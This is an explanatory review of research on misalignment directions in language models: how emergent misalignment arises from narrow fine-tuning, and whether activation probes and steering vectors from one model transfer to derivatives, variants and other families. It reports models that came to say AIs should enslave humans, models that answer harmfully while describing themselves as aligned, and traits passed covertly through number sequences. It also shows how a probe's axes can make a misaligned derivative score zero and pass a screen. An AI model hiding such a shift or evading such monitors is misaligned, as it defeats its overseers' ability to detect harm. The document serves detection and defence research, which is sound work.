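# Transfer of misalignment directions across language model families, sizes and tokenizers

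## What is a misalignment direction, and why can it not simply be copied to another model?

A misalignment direction is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents the difference inside a language model between acting as its developers intended and acting harmfully. Researchers find it by comparing the model's internal states in the two conditions, then use it to detect or suppress harmful behaviour. Alibaba, Google and Meta publish the weights of their Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, and anyone may train those models further and publish the resulting derivatives. There are far too many derivatives to question each one at length, so a single direction that worked for every model family would make screening them much easier. However, each model has its own internal coordinates, and a direction is expressed in the coordinates of the model it came from, so it cannot simply be copied to another.

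### Emergent misalignment

Interest in these directions grew out of a finding about fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, published in Nature in January 2026, Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans. On a set of selected questions it did so 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on the same insecure code when the user had asked for flawed examples, so the apparent intent behind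 the answers seems to matter as well as their content. The rate rose to about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1. The effect also appeared in a Qwen model that had only been pretrained, so safety training cannot be its sole cause. Other groups have since produced it with bad medical advice and risky financial advice, in Qwen, Gemma and Llama models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

### Activations and the residual stream

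A language model's tokenizer first splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. This running sum is called the residual stream, and its value at one token and one layer is called an activation.

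A model's hidden size is how many numbers each activation contains, and it is the same at every layer. Qwen-14B has a hidden size of 5,120, according to *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* by Soligo, Turner and colleagues. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model picks its next token from those scores.

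An activation is a point in a space with thousands of axes. Many concepts correspond to directions in that space, so the more a text has to do with a concept, the further its activations lie along that concept's direction. Misalignment appears to be one of these concepts.

### Difference in means

The usual way to find the direction is to subtract one average from another:

v = mean(misaligned) − mean(aligned)

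Each mean is an average of activations at the same layer. Two recipes go by this formula, and they differ in what they average.

One way to find a misalignment direction is to subtract a model's activations before fine-tuning from its activations after. Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, ran the same 115 prompts through a model fine-tuned on insecure code and the model it started from, and took the activation at the last token of each prompt. Because the prompts are identical, any difference must come from the fine-tuning, but it may come from anything the fine-tuning changed. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports the same subtraction on the first few tokens of random web text. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the difference decoded to words such as "stocks",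 "investments" and "high", and adding it to the activations made the model bring up growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista. A vector found this way can therefore carry the topic of the training data along with the misalignment.

As a control for this, Syed trained a Qwen model in the same way on secure code. The resulting direction separated the trained model from the original no better than guessing, with an effect size of zero. This counts against the idea that training on code is enough to create the direction. The lack of any effect is surprising, because Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) found in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* that harmless fine-tuning can also shift activations substantially. One control on one small model does not settle how much of v reflects the topic of the training data.

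The other recipe contrasts answers. Soligo and colleagues average the activations over misaligned responses and subtract the average over aligned ones. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated version. Given a trait such as "evil" and a description of it, a pipeline writes prompts that draw out evil and non-evil responses, then takes the difference between their average activations. This version needs no fine-tuned model, because an ordinary chat model can produce both kinds of answer when prompted. In both versions, the responses being compared contain different text, so the vector may pick up the vocabulary of harmful answers as well as whatever produces them. The two recipes may not give the same vector in the same model, so a comparison between models should use the same recipe throughout.

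### From a direction to a score

To read an activation with v, one takes the dot product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. If v has length 1 (divide it by its own length to get there), the dot product is the distance the activation reaches along v. Nghiem and colleagues turn this into a measurement of a whole model. They run 115 neutral prompts through a fine-tuned model, average the activations at the last input token, take the dot product with a direction u of length 1, and subtract the same quantity for the model before fine-tuning:

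score = mean(derivative) · u − mean(base) · u

They do this for seven directions, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, whereas a simple screen would use one. Any derivative that scores above a threshold then gets a fuller examination.

In the two-model recipe, if v is the difference between a derivative and its base, that derivative's score on the same prompts is the length of v. This score is positive by construction, even if the derivative was trained on cookery, so only the scores of other derivatives are informative.

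A direction used in this way is a probe. The same vector can also serve as a steering vector, which changes the activation during a run instead of measuring it. The new activation is h′ = h − αv, where h is the original activation and α sets the strength. Anthropic used its vectors both ways. The "evil" vector was active before the model gave an evil response, and adding it made the model talk about unethical acts. Subtracting it after harmful fine-tuning reversed much of the damage but reduced general ability somewhat. Screening needs only the probe, and a vector's success in one use is weak evidence that it will work in the other. A feature that accompanies misalignment without causing it can work well as a probe but be useless for steering. Conversely, a large enough change in almost any direction may disrupt a behaviour, even if the vector is unrelated to it.

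### Different sizes

The most obvious obstacle to copying is that the lists have different lengths. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Small Language Models*, give the dimensions of three models that recur in this field:

| Model | Layers | Hidden size | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 1,536 | about 152,000 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 2,304 | about 256,000 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 2,048 | about 128,000 |

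A direction from the Qwen model has 1,536 entries and an activation in the Gemma model has 2,304, so their dot product is undefined. A direction from layer 20 of the Qwen model also cannot be applied at the same layer of the Llama model, which has no layer 20. And because the vocabularies differ, the same sentence may become nine tokens in one model and eleven in another, which makes it unclear which activations to compare.

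These mismatches are easy to notice because the program stops with an error. The problem is harder to detect when two models have the same hidden size. Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-1B both have a hidden size of 2,048, so a direction copied from one to the other will always produce a score, even though that score is meaningless.

### Why the axes are arbitrary

The reason is that a model's behaviour does not fix the axes of its activation space. Take an activation h, written as a row, and a weight matrix W through which the next layer reads it. The layer works with the product hW. Now rotate every activation by an orthogonal matrix Q, one that turns the space without stretching it, so that QQᵀ = I, the matrix that changes nothing. Replace W by QᵀW. The layer then computes

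(hQ)(QᵀW) = h(QQᵀ)W = hW

which is what it computed before. The matrices that write to the residual stream need the opposite change, from W to WQ, so that their contributions arrive already rotated. Between layers, a transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models) also rescales each activation by its length. Rotation leaves length alone, so this step does no harm. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove the result for a whole transformer, from the first embedding matrix to the last output matrix. Their proof covers models with a normalization step called RMSNorm, and they show how to convert models with the older LayerNorm. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) confirms the equality numerically, to about fourteen decimal places, and also confirms that rotating the activations without adjusting the weights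 does change the output.

To see how this affects a probe, suppose model A has a hidden size of two. Its average activation on some neutral prompts is (2, 1), and the average for a misaligned derivative of A is (5, 1). The difference is (3, 0), and scaling it to length 1 gives the direction (1, 0). The derivative's score is its distance from A along this direction, which is 5 − 2 = 3.

Model B is model A with every activation rotated 90 degrees anticlockwise, which sends (x, y) to (−y, x), and the weights adjusted to match. The averages become (−1, 2) for the base and (−1, 5) for the derivative. The direction computed in B is (0, 1), which again gives the derivative a score of 5 − 2 = 3. The direction copied from A, (1, 0), picks out only the first entry, which is −1 for both the base and the derivative, so the misaligned derivative scores 0 and passes the check.

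The two derivatives still behave identically, so no set of questions could tell them apart. If the weights for some output token in A are (1, 2), the derivative gives that token a score of 5 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 7. In B the same weights, turned along with everything else, are (−2, 1), and the score is again (−1)(−2) + 5 × 1 = 7.

An angle of 90 degrees is a special case in two dimensions, but in a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly every rotation turns a direction by close to that much. After a random rotation in d dimensions, the cosine of the angle between the old direction and the new one is typically about 1/√d in size, or 0.02 for a hidden size of 2,048. A true score of 3, measured along the old direction, would shrink to about 0.07 in size and be as likely negative as positive.

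### Do real models differ in this way?

A model could in principle use any axes, but there is some evidence that the ones training produces are not wholly arbitrary. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied a 200-million-parameter model with a hidden size of 1,280 and found that in a typical layer 20 to 60 coordinates took extreme values, which would almost never happen with randomly chosen axes. They suspect Adam, the standard training algorithm, because it adjusts each coordinate separately. When they rotated a trained model's axes and adjusted the weights to compensate, its error changed by less than the variation between training runs, so the model does not depend on those special axes. If Adam is responsible, that explains why some axes stand out, but it gives no reason for axis 300 to carry the same concept in two models.

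*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) is the closest thing to a direct test. It compared nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small research model with a hidden size of 512, that share a design and size but were trained from different random seeds. The rotation that best aligned one copy's activations with another's was statistically indistinguishable from a random rotation. Difference-in-means vectors for sentiment, names and the size of numbers, moved unchanged from one model to the others, failed in an unexpected way, altering the other models' output 1.8 to 10 times as much as the source model's. That measure records how much the output changed, whether or not it changed as intended, so a copied steering vector may well act as a strong disturbance.

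Reading features with the fitted rotation raised the average correlation between the same feature's activity in two copies from nearly zero to between 0.25 and 0.44. This suggests that the copies share much, but not all, of their content and represent the shared part in different coordinates. However, these are tiny models of a single design. Qwen and Llama differ in training data, depth and tokenizer as well as in seed, and there is no reason to expect a pure rotation between them.

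### Three questions behind the word "transfer"

Papers use "transfer" for results that answer quite different questions, and a yes to one of them leaves the others open.

Syed computed a misalignment direction in each of four small models, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral families. In every case, the direction separated the fine-tuned model's activations from the original's with 99.6% accuracy. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Syed used the same 115 prompts to compute and test the direction, and any steady shift would separate the two models equally well. Better evidence is that subtracting the direction reduced the unwanted behaviour in all four models. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a different method on GPT-4o and found several "misaligned persona" features, one of which predicts whether a model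 will be misaligned. The evidence is stronger still within a single base model, where Soligo and colleagues found that derivatives trained on different harmful datasets share nearly the same direction.

Two models can each have a misalignment direction without the two directions having much in common. One might consist largely of a medical topic, and the other of a villainous persona. Testing whether they correspond requires an activation map, a function fitted on the same text in both models that converts vectors from one model's activation space to the other's. Researchers can then check whether the converted direction is close to the second model's own direction, and whether it does better than a random vector of the same length.

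A threshold set on one model may not work on another, because even a perfectly translated direction gives a score on the target model's own scale. Nghiem and colleagues found that the average length of an activation varied about 80-fold between the models they studied. A shift of one per cent of that length could be 0.5 in one model and 40 in another, so a threshold of 5 would miss the first and flag the second. They divide by the base model's average length to make scores comparable, but still warn that a change of architecture may require recalibration. Recalibration requires derivatives of the new base model already known to be safe or dangerous, and anyone who has those can compute a native direction from them.

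## How well does one direction serve all the derivatives of a single base model?

Transfer is easiest between derivatives of one base model because they normally keep its hidden size, layers and tokenizer, so a direction found in one can be used to score another without translation. How well this works depends on the derivatives' training data. Models trained on different kinds of bad advice share nearly the same direction, but a direction from bad advice may fail to detect misalignment in a model trained on insecure code or profanity.

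### From medical advice to extreme sports

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test, in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, which has 48 layers, using LoRA. This method freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, called an adapter, for each chosen weight matrix. An adapter's rank is the number of independent directions in which it can change that matrix's output. They trained one model to give bad medical advice, using nine rank-1 adapters, and it gave misaligned answers 11.25% of the time. They trained another to recommend extreme sports, using 336 adapters of higher rank, seven in each layer, and it gave misaligned answers 20.2% of the time.

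The researchers computed the medical model's misalignment direction and then ablated it, which means removing whatever an activation h has along the direction v:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

Steering subtracts the same multiple of the unit vector v from every activation, whereas ablation subtracts each activation's own component along v. Ablating a single vector cut the medical model's misaligned answers from 11.25% to 1%. A single vector from the medical model also cut the sports model's misaligned answers from 20.2% to 4.5%. That vector came from a much smaller fine-tune on a different subject, so medical vocabulary cannot account for its effect.

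A large enough disturbance might also reduce misalignment, so the result needs a specificity control. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) provides one for the same base model. Removing a small set of directions for a reckless persona from a fine-tuned model as it wrote its answers eliminated 36% of the misalignment, while removing the same number of random directions made almost no difference. Nadaf also compared the activation shifts in three published fine-tunes, on medical, financial and sports advice. Their similarity was 0.90, where 1 would be identical, compared with 0.11 for random adapters of matching size.

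### A cosine of 0.04

One finding seems to contradict all this. Soligo and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with just one rank-1 adapter. An adapter of this kind consists of two vectors, A and B. The dot product of A with the incoming activation gives a number, and the adapter adds that multiple of B to the residual stream. B is therefore a steering vector whose strength varies from token to token. One would expect it to resemble the shared misalignment direction, but its cosine with that direction at the same layer was only 0.04. (A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, 0 that they are perpendicular, and −1 that they are opposite.)

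Two random vectors typically have a cosine of about 1/√d in magnitude, or 0.014 for a hidden size of 5,120. A cosine of 0.04 is nearly three times that, and random vectors would be that far from perpendicular less than once in 200 tries. On the cosine alone, though, the two vectors still have very little in common, since only 0.16% of B's squared length (the squared cosine, 0.0016) lies along the shared direction.

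Removing the shared direction from B reduced misalignment by 30%, a large effect for such a small part of the vector. Removing the direction from the residual stream reduced misalignment by 76% when done at the same layer and by 98% when done at every layer. Most of B may therefore be noise that has little to do with misalignment. The researchers also suspect that different vectors cause similar changes in later layers. When they steered the original model separately with B and with the shared direction, the resulting changes reached a cosine similarity of 0.42, well above that for random vectors.

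The vectors in an adapter's weights are therefore a poor substitute for activations in screening. A probe should probably also read activations some layers after the point where fine-tuning changed the model, though a screener will not always know where that is.

### Where convergence stops

The medical, financial and sports datasets are very similar, since in each one someone asks for advice and gets a reckless answer. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, suspected that this shared format explains much of the agreement. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-3.1-32B on several datasets, including insecure code and unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a fondness for badly played recorder music. They also rewrote the medical and aesthetic datasets as code without changing the content.

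Style may matter as well as format. In a 2025 draft on the forum LessWrong, Hunter compared six vectors from derivatives of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct made by three research groups. One group had trained models on medical, financial and sports advice, and a researcher elsewhere had repeated the medical training. Hunter had trained the other two models, one on helpful answers full of profanity and one on openly malicious answers.

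The widest range of advice appears in Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, who fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on medical, financial, sports, legal and security advice, and on insecure code. These are some of the cosines from the three studies:

| Base model | Training data compared | Cosine | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | medical and financial advice | 0.77 | Li and colleagues |
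| OLMo-3.1-32B | medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 | Li and colleagues |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 | Li and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-32B | medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 | Li and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-32B | medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 | Li and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-32B | medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 | Li and colleagues |
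| Llama-3.1-8B | medical advice, two research groups | 0.85 | Hunter |
| Llama-3.1-8B | financial and sports advice | 0.75 | Hunter |
| Llama-3.1-8B | profanity and malicious answers | 0.41 | Hunter |
| Llama-3.1-8B | medical advice and profanity | −0.24 | Hunter |
| Qwen2.5-32B | legal and security advice | 0.81 | Weckauff and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-32B | medical advice and legal or security advice | 0.70 to 0.72 | Weckauff and colleagues |

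A low cosine shrinks the probe's score. If a derivative's activations have shifted by 10 along its own direction, a probe whose cosine with that direction is 0.77 gives a score of 7.7, and one whose cosine is −0.04 gives −0.4. On these figures, an OLMo screen built from medical advice would flag the model trained on financial advice but not the one trained on insecure code.

Li and colleagues also tried an ablation on OLMo. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.28%. The two directions are almost perpendicular, not opposite, so removing one leaves the other nearly intact, and the rise must come from something else the ablation removed. The result shows that removing one derivative's direction can make another more misaligned, but without a random direction for comparison, it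 is hard to know how unusual such a rise is.

A misalignment direction may not reliably predict how harmful a model's answers are, even in the model it came from. The same researchers added random tokens to the end of test questions, which changed how harmful the answers were, and checked whether the direction predicted those changes. For models trained on insecure code, the correlation was 0.69 in Qwen3.5-27B but −0.06 in Gemma-3-27B.

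Hunter concludes that there are several independent kinds of misalignment. On average, the medical vectors were at an angle of 100 degrees to the profanity and malicious ones. However, the vectors came from slightly different layers, which may have widened the angle, and Hunter did only one training run per condition. The profane and malicious models also came from the same laboratory, so their distance from the rest may partly reflect how Hunter trained them. When used for steering, the profanity and malicious vectors were 57–64% effective on the advice models by Hunter's measure, whereas the advice vectors were only 12–15% effective on the profane and malicious models. Vectors that are almost perpendicular can evidently still push a model towards similar behaviour.

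Weckauff and colleagues report more encouraging results. They asked six models to describe themselves by choosing between descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI. The models trained on medical, financial and sports advice chose the misaligned one in 96–100% of runs. The models trained on legal advice, security advice and insecure code always chose the aligned one, even though they answered 65–97% of test questions harmfully at least once in ten attempts. The direction for harmful answers in the medical model was still close to those in the legal and security models. Within each model, the direction for harmful answers was nearly perpendicular to the direction for the model describing itself as misaligned. A probe for harm could therefore catch a harmful model that describes itself as aligned.

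Weckauff and colleagues then trained a probe on each model and tested it on the other five. The probes did better than chance in all 30 combinations, including those with insecure code. Beating chance is a weak standard for a screening tool, though. Every model also answered the same 350 questions, so the probes may partly detect which questions tend to draw harmful answers.

Sibling models also appear to share some of the components that produce the direction. A model's attention heads are units, several in each layer, that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B separately on medical, financial and sports advice. They copied the output of one head at a time from each fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far the activations at layer 23 moved towards misalignment.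 Of the 368 heads tested, three were among the five with the largest effect in all three models. Random rankings would almost never produce even one such head.

They then replaced the output of each model's top five heads with the original model's output:

| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
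| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Haseeb and Tahir exchanged the three shared heads between the fine-tuned models, which preserved 59–119% of the heads' effect on how strongly a model preferred a fixed misaligned answer to an aligned one. They tested this on only nine prompts. The overlap may be somewhat inflated because they computed all three directions from answers written by the medical model. All three datasets again consist of bad advice, so the study does not show whether fine-tuning on insecure code works through the same heads.

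A screen for one base model should therefore include several directions, from code and hostile personas as well as bad advice. This adds little compute, since the same activations can be scored against all of them.

### Base, instruct and specialised variants

The models so far were fine-tuned from the same release. But developers publish several variants of a model: a pretrained-only version, an Instruct version that follows requests, and sometimes versions for mathematics or long reasoning. People fine-tune all of these, so it would be useful if one direction worked for all of them.

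Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, tested this with steering vectors for mathematical reasoning. They froze a model's weights and used reinforcement learning to train one vector per layer, then inserted them into another variant with the same hidden size and depth. In the table below, 1 means the borrowed vectors helped as much as the recipient's own, 0 means they did not help, and a negative number means they hurt performance.

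| Vectors from | Inserted into | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Instruct | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Instruct | Pretrained | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Pretrained | Math | 0.36 | 0.32 | n/a |
| Math | Pretrained | 0.32 | 0.74 | n/a |
| Instruct | Math | 0.21 | 0.05 | n/a |
| Math | Instruct | 0.31 | −0.34 | n/a |

Vectors from a pretrained model worked fairly well in its Instruct version, and better than vectors transferred from Instruct to pretrained. The Math variants were less compatible. In the 7B group, the Math vectors made the Instruct model worse but achieved 0.74 in the pretrained model. A more likely explanation than a simple shift in the Math model's coordinates is that the Instruct model responds differently to the same vectors, since such a shift should have made them fail in the pretrained model too.

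These figures may overstate how well a misalignment probe would transfer. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer worked mainly by making answers begin with "To", and adding that word to the prompt achieved about three quarters of the gain. Some of the gain from using another model's vector may come from simple output patterns like this one, which any closely related model would share.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, compared OLMo-3-7B-Instruct with OLMo-3-7B-Think, a variant that reasons at length before it answers. They computed directions in each variant for ten traits, four of them a love of some animal and the other six emotions. One variant wrote text under a prompt that gave it a trait, and the other tried to predict that text while steered with its own direction for the trait. Steering reduced the Instruct model's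 prediction error by 61.3% on its own text and by 57.3% on text from the Think model. Steering OLMo did not help it predict ordinary text from Qwen2.5-7B, which belongs to another family, and made it worse at predicting Qwen's number sequences. The two OLMo variants thus have directions with much the same effect, but the experiment did not test whether one variant's direction would work in the other.

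Number sequences can pass a preference from one model to another, an effect called subliminal learning. A "teacher" model instructed to love cats writes lists of numbers, researchers filter out anything that might refer to cats, and a "student" model trains on the rest. When both were Qwen2.5-7B, the student named cats as its favourite animal 67.7% of the time, up from 2.0%. Blank and colleagues found that the student does this largely by learning the teacher's steering vector. The preference did not pass from Qwen to OLMo or from OLMo to Qwen. It also did not pass from Qwen2.5-7B to the 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B and 14B Qwen2.5 models, where the rate changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points. The models appear to need a shared pretraining run, which models in the same family do not always have. A direction for Qwen2.5-7B should therefore work on models derived from it, but not necessarily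 on every Qwen2.5 model.

### Why a shared starting point preserves coordinates

Fine-tuning could in principle rotate a model's activations and adjust its weights to match, but the training gradient doesn't push it that way, because the combined change leaves the model's error the same. Random variation in training may still cause some drift.

The rotation would also require an enormous change. If W is a weight matrix and Q a random rotation, WQ is as large as W and almost unrelated to it, so

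‖WQ − W‖² ≈ ‖W‖² + ‖W‖² = 2‖W‖²

where ‖W‖ is the overall size of the matrix. The change would be about 1.4 times as large as the weights themselves, while fine-tuning usually alters them by a small fraction. LoRA restricts the change further. A rank-32 adapter can alter a matrix's output in at most 32 directions, far too few to rotate a space of 5,120. The adapters in the experiments on Qwen2.5-14B also left the matrices that convert tokens to activations, and activations to token scores, as they were, which fixes the coordinates at both ends of the model.

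Shared coordinates alone do not explain why separate fine-tunes arrive at the same direction. Nadaf's results suggest that the direction exists before fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the same responses through the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct twice, first after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and then after one describing a cautious speaker. The differences between the two runs gave a few persona directions for each of four domains, including code, and these overlapped heavily. Blocking them throughout a harmful fine-tune reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions only reduced them to 27.5%. Blocking the persona directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was being trained on, so the intervention was not precise. If harmful fine-tuning usually draws on directions like these, a screener could compute them from the base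 model without first training a misaligned derivative. The insecure-code results from Li and colleagues give reason to doubt that this would catch everything.

Heavier training could erode the inherited coordinates, most likely through long further pretraining that updates every weight, a new tokenizer with retrained token vectors, or pruning that removes part of the hidden size. There is little direct evidence on how much training this takes, but derivatives clearly differ in how far they move from the base model. In Hunter's comparison, the advice models had an average similarity to the base of 0.61, and the profane and malicious ones only 0.15. A sensible precaution is to run the derivative and its base on the same neutral text and compare their activations. If the activations differ greatly, a low score on the old direction is not evidence that the derivative is safe. Even with intact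 coordinates, measuring a shift from the base model assumes that the base was aligned, and a calibrated detector has failed on models that were misaligned at the start.

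## Do separately trained models represent the same concepts in the same way?

If one language model represents two texts as broadly similar, a separately trained model usually does too. Fine distinctions match much less often, and some behaviours have a direction in one model with no clear counterpart in another. Models derived from a base model inherit its coordinates, but Alibaba, Meta and Google train their base models from scratch, so their model families share no inherited coordinates. A misalignment direction can transfer between families only if the target model has a counterpart to it.

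### Comparing models without comparing coordinates

Because the axes are arbitrary and the hidden sizes differ, researchers run the same texts through both models and check whether texts with similar representations in one also have similar representations in the other.

One such measure is mutual nearest neighbours. For each text, find the k closest texts in each model, count how many appear on both lists and divide by k. The average over all texts is the score. Here is an example with k = 1 and four questions:

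| Question about | Activation in model A | Activation in model B | Nearest neighbour in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| a burn | (5, 0) | (0, 0, 5) | a headache |
| a headache | (4, 3) | (0, 3, 4) | a burn |
| shares | (0, 5) | (5, 0, 0) | a loan |
| a loan | (−3, 4) | (4, −3, 0) | shares |

All these activations have length 5, so each question's nearest neighbour is the one with which it has the largest dot product. In model A, the burn question has a dot product of 5 × 4 + 0 × 3 = 20 with the headache question, 0 with the shares question and −15 with the loan question. In model B, the values are 20, 0 and 0. Every question has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the score is 1, even though model B has an extra dimension. Rotating either model's activations would not change their dot products or the score.

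Unrelated models share some neighbours by chance. Their expected score is k/(n − 1) for n texts, which is 1/3 here and about 0.01 for 1,024 texts with k = 10.

The other common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), also takes distances into account. Let X hold one model's activations, with a row for each text and the average row subtracted, and let Y hold the other's. Then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

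where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is 1 if one model is a rotated or uniformly rescaled copy of the other. For the four questions it is 0.89, because the two models place the medical and financial questions at different distances from each other.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they learn from. They gave three reasons: fewer representations work for a model that must perform many tasks, a larger model is more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions.

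The best-known evidence in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" comes from comparing language models with vision models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. The better a language model predicted text, the more it agreed with the vision models about which items were nearest neighbours. However, the highest score was only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and the paper leaves open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

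*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some of this apparent convergence comes from how researchers measure it. The CKA of two unrelated sets of activations rises as the hidden size grows relative to the number of texts, so wider models look more alike. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. For Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, the best match is the highest of 28 × 16 = 448 scores, so it can be high by chance.

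Their correction is to shuffle the texts in one model, so that the activations no longer correspond, and recompute the score many times, including the search for the best layers. The score that only 5% of the shuffles exceed becomes the new zero:

calibrated score = (raw score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

The correction sets scores below the threshold to zero and rescales the rest, so a raw score of 0.8 with a threshold of 0.7 becomes 0.33. After this correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

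Even that may overstate the similarity, because with only 1,024 images to choose from, the nearest neighbour may just be the least dissimilar one available. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues enlarged the pool to 15 million images in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), the score between a language model and a vision model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The two models shared broad categories but arranged the items within them differently. Scores between models trained on the same kind of data held up well as the pool grew, which is more encouraging for a comparison of Qwen with Llama.

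### How similar are language models to each other?

Raw similarity scores between language models are often high, but they vary widely and do not always reflect which models are related. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) reports moderate to high CKA for most pairs of instruction-tuned models. Among 23 models from eight families, *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) found scores from 0.106 to 0.92 on Wikipedia text. Models from the same family were usually more alike, yet the lowest score was between two sizes of Gemma 3. Gemma models were also generally less similar to models from other families. In *Symmetric Divergence and Normalized Similarity* (2026), most pairs that did not involve Llama scored above 0.8, so CKA could barely distinguish Qwen from Mistral. However, it gave a low score to a distilled model and the Qwen2.5 family it came from.

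Models can also score high without any training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between models with random weights, compared with 0.612 between trained models. Much of the similarity may therefore come from the models' common design and from the input.

Usama and Chang also compared 14 trained models on 800 reasoning problems. They divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict whether the answer would be correct. The average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. The first figure is probably inflated because the hidden sizes were larger than the number of problems, but the drop is large. It suggests that misalignment directions may transfer poorly, since they concern how a model responds and may lie in the layers that differ most.

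*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) gives the clearest comparison of broad and fine structure. Wu and Khosla ranked pairs of texts by distance in each of 16 models and correlated the rankings between models. The average correlation was about 0.53 over all pairs, but only about 0.10 when each text was compared with its closest 0.5%. Some of the models were old or of a different design, such as GPT-2, so current models may agree more closely. These results are consistent with those of Gröger and colleagues, who tested whether similarity rises as models become more capable, not how high it is.

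Wu and Khosla then altered the texts given to one model in each pair. Changes of logical scope, such as moving a "not" so that it applies to a different part of the sentence, reduced the similarity more than changes to syntax or to who did what. Good and bad medical advice can differ by a single word like "not", so finding that two models represent medical questions similarly is little evidence that they represent harmful advice similarly.

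Layers do not match one to one either. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) fitted activation maps for 42 pairings of seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. The maps worked best when each target layer drew on a band of neighbouring source layers, and did worse on every retrieval measure when it drew on only one. The maps' success across families is good evidence that the models share content, at least for everyday prompts.

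### The argument for a linear map

If two models share content, a simple function might convert one model's activations into the other's. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) argue in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* that this function could be affine, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a constant.

They start from the idea that models trained on the same data learn the same features, such as "medical" or "in French". Each text activates a few of these, and together they give a point u in a large shared space. No model has enough dimensions for the whole space, so each keeps a linear projection of it:

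h_S = uP_S + b_S
h_T = uP_T + b_T

Here h_S and h_T are the source and target activations, P_S and P_T are the projections, and b_S and b_T are constants. To get from one model to the other, work back from h_S to u and then apply the target's projection. Both steps are affine, so the combination is too:

h_T ≈ h_S A + b

The weak point is recovering u from the source model, because a projection discards information that cannot be restored. Suppose the shared space has features for medicine, finance and malice, but the source model keeps only the first two and the target keeps only medicine and malice. A map from source to target can predict the target's medicine value exactly, but it has no information about malice unless malice is correlated with medicine or finance. The map would still look almost perfect on ordinary text, where malice is rare.

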